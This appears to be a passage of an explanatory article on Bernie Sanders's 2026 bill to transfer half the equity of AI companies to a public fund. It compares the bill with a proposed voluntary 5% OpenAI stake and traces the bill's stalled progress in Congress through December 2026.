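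Sacks gave this warning about complete government control before Sanders had released the bill. With half of the votes, a commission could block a company's decisions but not design its chatbot. Still, his argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage. If he is right that the government and the AI companies are already growing too close, a smaller stake acquired through friendly talks with the White House should also worry him. Later the same day, Trump told reporters he was considering such a stake.

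### Voluntary stakes

Trump said that a public share in the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He also said that if people benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better." Sanders, by contrast, wants public ownership partly so that people can stop AI projects they dislike.

The idea predates Sanders's essay. Ma reports, citing the news site NOTUS, that Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund, and Fortune (2026) asked whether Altman had been "building the fire" that Sanders lit. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby recall that Sanders opposed the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidized semiconductor factories, because taxpayers would get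 no equity in return.

Altman asked to meet Sanders soon after the essay appeared, and they talked for nearly an hour. Munis reported that Altman agreed the public should own part of the AI companies but said he couldn't support 50%. Sanders called the meeting a "good discussion" but told reporters that he and the industry were talking about "two very different things". Roll Call quoted him as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", which a small shareholder doesn't have.

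The talks became more specific on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) valued that stake at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. OpenAI wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% too. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary.

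The table compares a 5% stake with the bill. The figures assume that every company the bill covers would take part, that together they are worth the $14 trillion implied by Sanders's estimate, and that the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year.

| | Voluntary stake of 5% | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that agree | Every company with more than $200 million in AI sales |
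| New shares for each 100 existing ones | About 5.3 | 100 |
| What a 10% owner would have left | 9.5% | 5% |
| Value of the fund | $700 billion | $7 trillion |
| Yearly payment per person | About $100 | About $1,030 |
| Power over the companies | Undecided, but small | Half of the votes, and board seats |

Even $100 is optimistic, because it would require every company to join. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. If OpenAI alone gave 5%, the same formula would produce about $6 per person each year. If it gave 1%, the lowest figure in circulation, each person would get little more than $1 a year.

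Anthropic seems to have been the least involved. In *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Trump's remarks caught the company off guard and that it was not discussing equity with the administration. However, Anthropic had supported something similar in a policy paper, which proposed investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatened.

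Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18. Bessent's version would leave out most adults, including those most likely to lose a job to AI in the next few years.

It is also hard to call the offer "voluntary" when the government receiving it was deciding when OpenAI could release its products. The White House had recently asked the company to limit its GPT 5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. As Axios pointed out, a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would gain financially from allowing such a model's release. The stake could therefore weaken the safety review even if nobody had struck a bargain. The bill would create the same conflict of interest with a stake ten times as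 large, though its commission would have a legal duty to consider public safety.

Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, thinks OpenAI wants the government's backing more than its approval. He expects a government stake to reassure investors before OpenAI sells shares to the public, because the government would have a reason to steer business to the company. He cites the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. Lutnick then reportedly called technology executives, including Musk, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, much more than those of other chipmakers.

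Some investors were equally suspicious and told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure of its motives, and Altman had proposed a public fund in 2021, well before he needed favors from Trump. But the offer would cost OpenAI no cash, and giving up 5% to gain goodwill is a small concession if the alternative under discussion is 50%.

### Party control, cosponsors and the committee

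On the day Sanders introduced the bill, more than three weeks before the poll became news, reporters doubted that it would pass. Roll Call wrote that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but that the broader idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in both parties and in the industry. Munis also thought the bill unlikely to pass and reported that no other senator had cosponsored it.

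Sanders said he was discussing the bill with other senators, but he didn't name any who supported it. He had not spoken to the White House about it. The largest AI companies did not answer questions about the bill before the deadline for an article in Columbia Gorge News.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June. In mid-August the record still showed one sponsor and no further action. The majority party decides which bills a committee considers, so the Republicans could stop this one without a vote.

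The bill would have faced procedural problems even with a friendly committee. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives, which usually sends back Senate bills that create a tax. Supporters would probably have had to attach Sanders's text to a tax bill the House had already passed. They would also have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, unless they used reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority. Reconciliation excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget. The tax might have qualified, but the new commission and the forced break-up of companies would have been much harder to include.

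Republican control explains why the bill got no hearing, but not why no Democrat cosponsored it. Verasight found that 82% of Democratic respondents supported the stock transfer, and cosponsoring a bill that is certain to fail normally carries little political risk for a senator. A month after Sanders publicized the poll, it had apparently not persuaded his colleagues to join him.

Sanders told reporters that AI companies "have a gun at our heads" because they can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who want to regulate them. The threat of such spending may well have discouraged some senators from signing on to the bill. But even a sympathetic Democrat could find plenty to dislike in it, including the power it would give Trump to choose the first commissioners, which Verasight hadn't asked about. The timing may also have mattered, since Congress spends most of August in recess. On 12 August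 Salon ran a commentary under a headline saying that the Senate was ignoring Sanders's AI warnings. It compared him to a character in *House of the Dragon* who foresees disasters but is ignored.

### Income, valuation and governance

A change of party control would not make the AI companies profitable or settle what they are worth. Patrick Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for almost 20 years, lists five questions the government would have to answer before creating one for AI: how it would get the stock, who would choose the companies, where the money would come from, how the fund would earn income, and what would happen if the companies did badly.

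The bill is fairly clear on the first three questions. The government would get the stock through a tax, the $200 million threshold would determine which companies owed the tax, and the fund would need no money to buy shares. Voluntary stakes would also avoid the cost of buying shares, but each company would decide whether to take part, and those most confident of large profits would have the least reason to give shares away.

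Income is a much bigger problem for the bill. Sanders told reporters that the yearly payments would come from the companies' dividends, but he acknowledged that many of the companies were not profitable, according to Roll Call. Asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, he said, "We will see what happens." The companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to provide the fund's $350 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. That is more than the roughly $630 billion in dividends that all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid in 2024. The AI companies would also be spending heavily on data centers at the same time.

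Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave a misleading answer to Schena's last question. In a June press release, it promised that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". But the fund, as the largest shareholder, would bear half of any loss.

Neither plan has a reliable starting value. Beatrice Nolan points out that a stake in OpenAI has no agreed market price until the company's shares begin trading. The $852 billion figure comes from a private funding round, and Mallaby argued that OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last round. If he is right, the valuation is based on less investment than it appears to be. This matters little for a donated 5%, because the public would accept whatever the shares turned out to be worth, but it matters more for a bill whose sponsor has promised a specific payment.

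The bill is much more specific about governance than the voluntary plan. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, said in early June that neither plan specified who would run the fund or whether its shares would carry voting rights. The text of Sanders's bill specified both nine days later. The voluntary plan still had no published answer on either point when OpenAI's offer became known in July.

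In February 2025, Trump ordered his officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Schena wrote in July 2026 that they had made little progress. Federal agencies had instead made about 30 investments, worth $27 billion, in industries such as semiconductors and critical minerals. Income from those investments goes to the government and is not set aside for any particular use. Schena saw no existing rule that would direct income from AI stock to people who had lost work to AI.

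He concluded that such a fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, all of which he thought were "in short supply in today's Washington". This was the most useful of the pessimistic forecasts because it applied to both plans. Even if Trump could get a donation of shares without the Senate votes that Sanders's bill needed, somebody would have to manage them for decades after Trump left office.

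### The legal risks

Critics of the bill say it would take private property without compensation. That objection hardly applies to a deal between OpenAI and the White House, because the company would choose to give its shares. But such a deal would be legally weaker without the explicit approval of Congress, which the bill would have.

Congressional approval may be essential. Patterson and Mallaby describe a lawsuit challenging the Intel stake on the grounds that the government can't own part of a publicly traded company unless Congress authorizes it. The administration paid for the Intel shares with money left over from the CHIPS Act, so it could at least point to a law that provided the funds. It had no similar law for AI companies, and several news outlets reported that a stake in OpenAI would probably require an act of Congress. Patterson mentioned one possible route, a House bill to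 renew the Defense Production Act. The bill would create a legal framework for federal equity stakes and retroactively approve the existing ones.

Voluntary stakes would therefore still have required Congress to pass a bill, in an election year and with little time left. Republicans would have found a 5% gift far easier to vote for than a 50% tax, but Patterson expected Congress to do nothing more in 2026 once members went home in August to campaign.

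### September to December

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to the Associated Press report, published in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

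Sanders had presented the wealth fund as a way for the public to slow AI down, with a commission voting against harmful decisions one company at a time. The new bill would slow AI down by law, without the government owning any shares. It would cover small and foreign-owned companies that the fund might never invest in, and it would not depend on commissioners who had to worry about next year's dividend.

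The two bills conflict financially, since a ban would probably lower share prices. R Street had found the same conflict between the fund and Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers. Sanders could reasonably reply that avoiding a catastrophe justifies smaller payments.

The Associated Press reported that the new bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, as reporters had said of the fund in June. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders had spent part of the previous week at a conference on AI with Republicans, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. In June, Bannon had called for the government to make AI companies hand over half of their equity, so the 50% figure had a prominent supporter on the right, although he had no vote in Congress.

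Voluntary stakes seem to have made no more progress than the bill. On 7 October, three months after the report about OpenAI's 5%, the blogger Cameron (2026) still described an AI wealth fund in *Silicon Valley Socialism* as an idea that was "circulating". By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to selling shares to the public. Doing so would give a donated stake a market price, but also bring in many new shareholders who might object to the gift.

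Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which weakens the most common reason for expecting the bill to fail. The win came too late to help S. 4825, which lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it and seek cosponsors again. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump has spoken warmly of a partnership with the companies but has not endorsed taking half of their stock.

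As forecast in June, the bill had not become law by early December. The forecasts were easy to make, because only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and this one had a single sponsor, who was in the minority. In July, InvestmentNews also judged that public ownership was far from becoming law. The Next Web was less accurate when it concluded that only the form of the public's claim on AI's gains was still in question. Five months later, Congress had approved neither a compulsory transfer nor a voluntary one.
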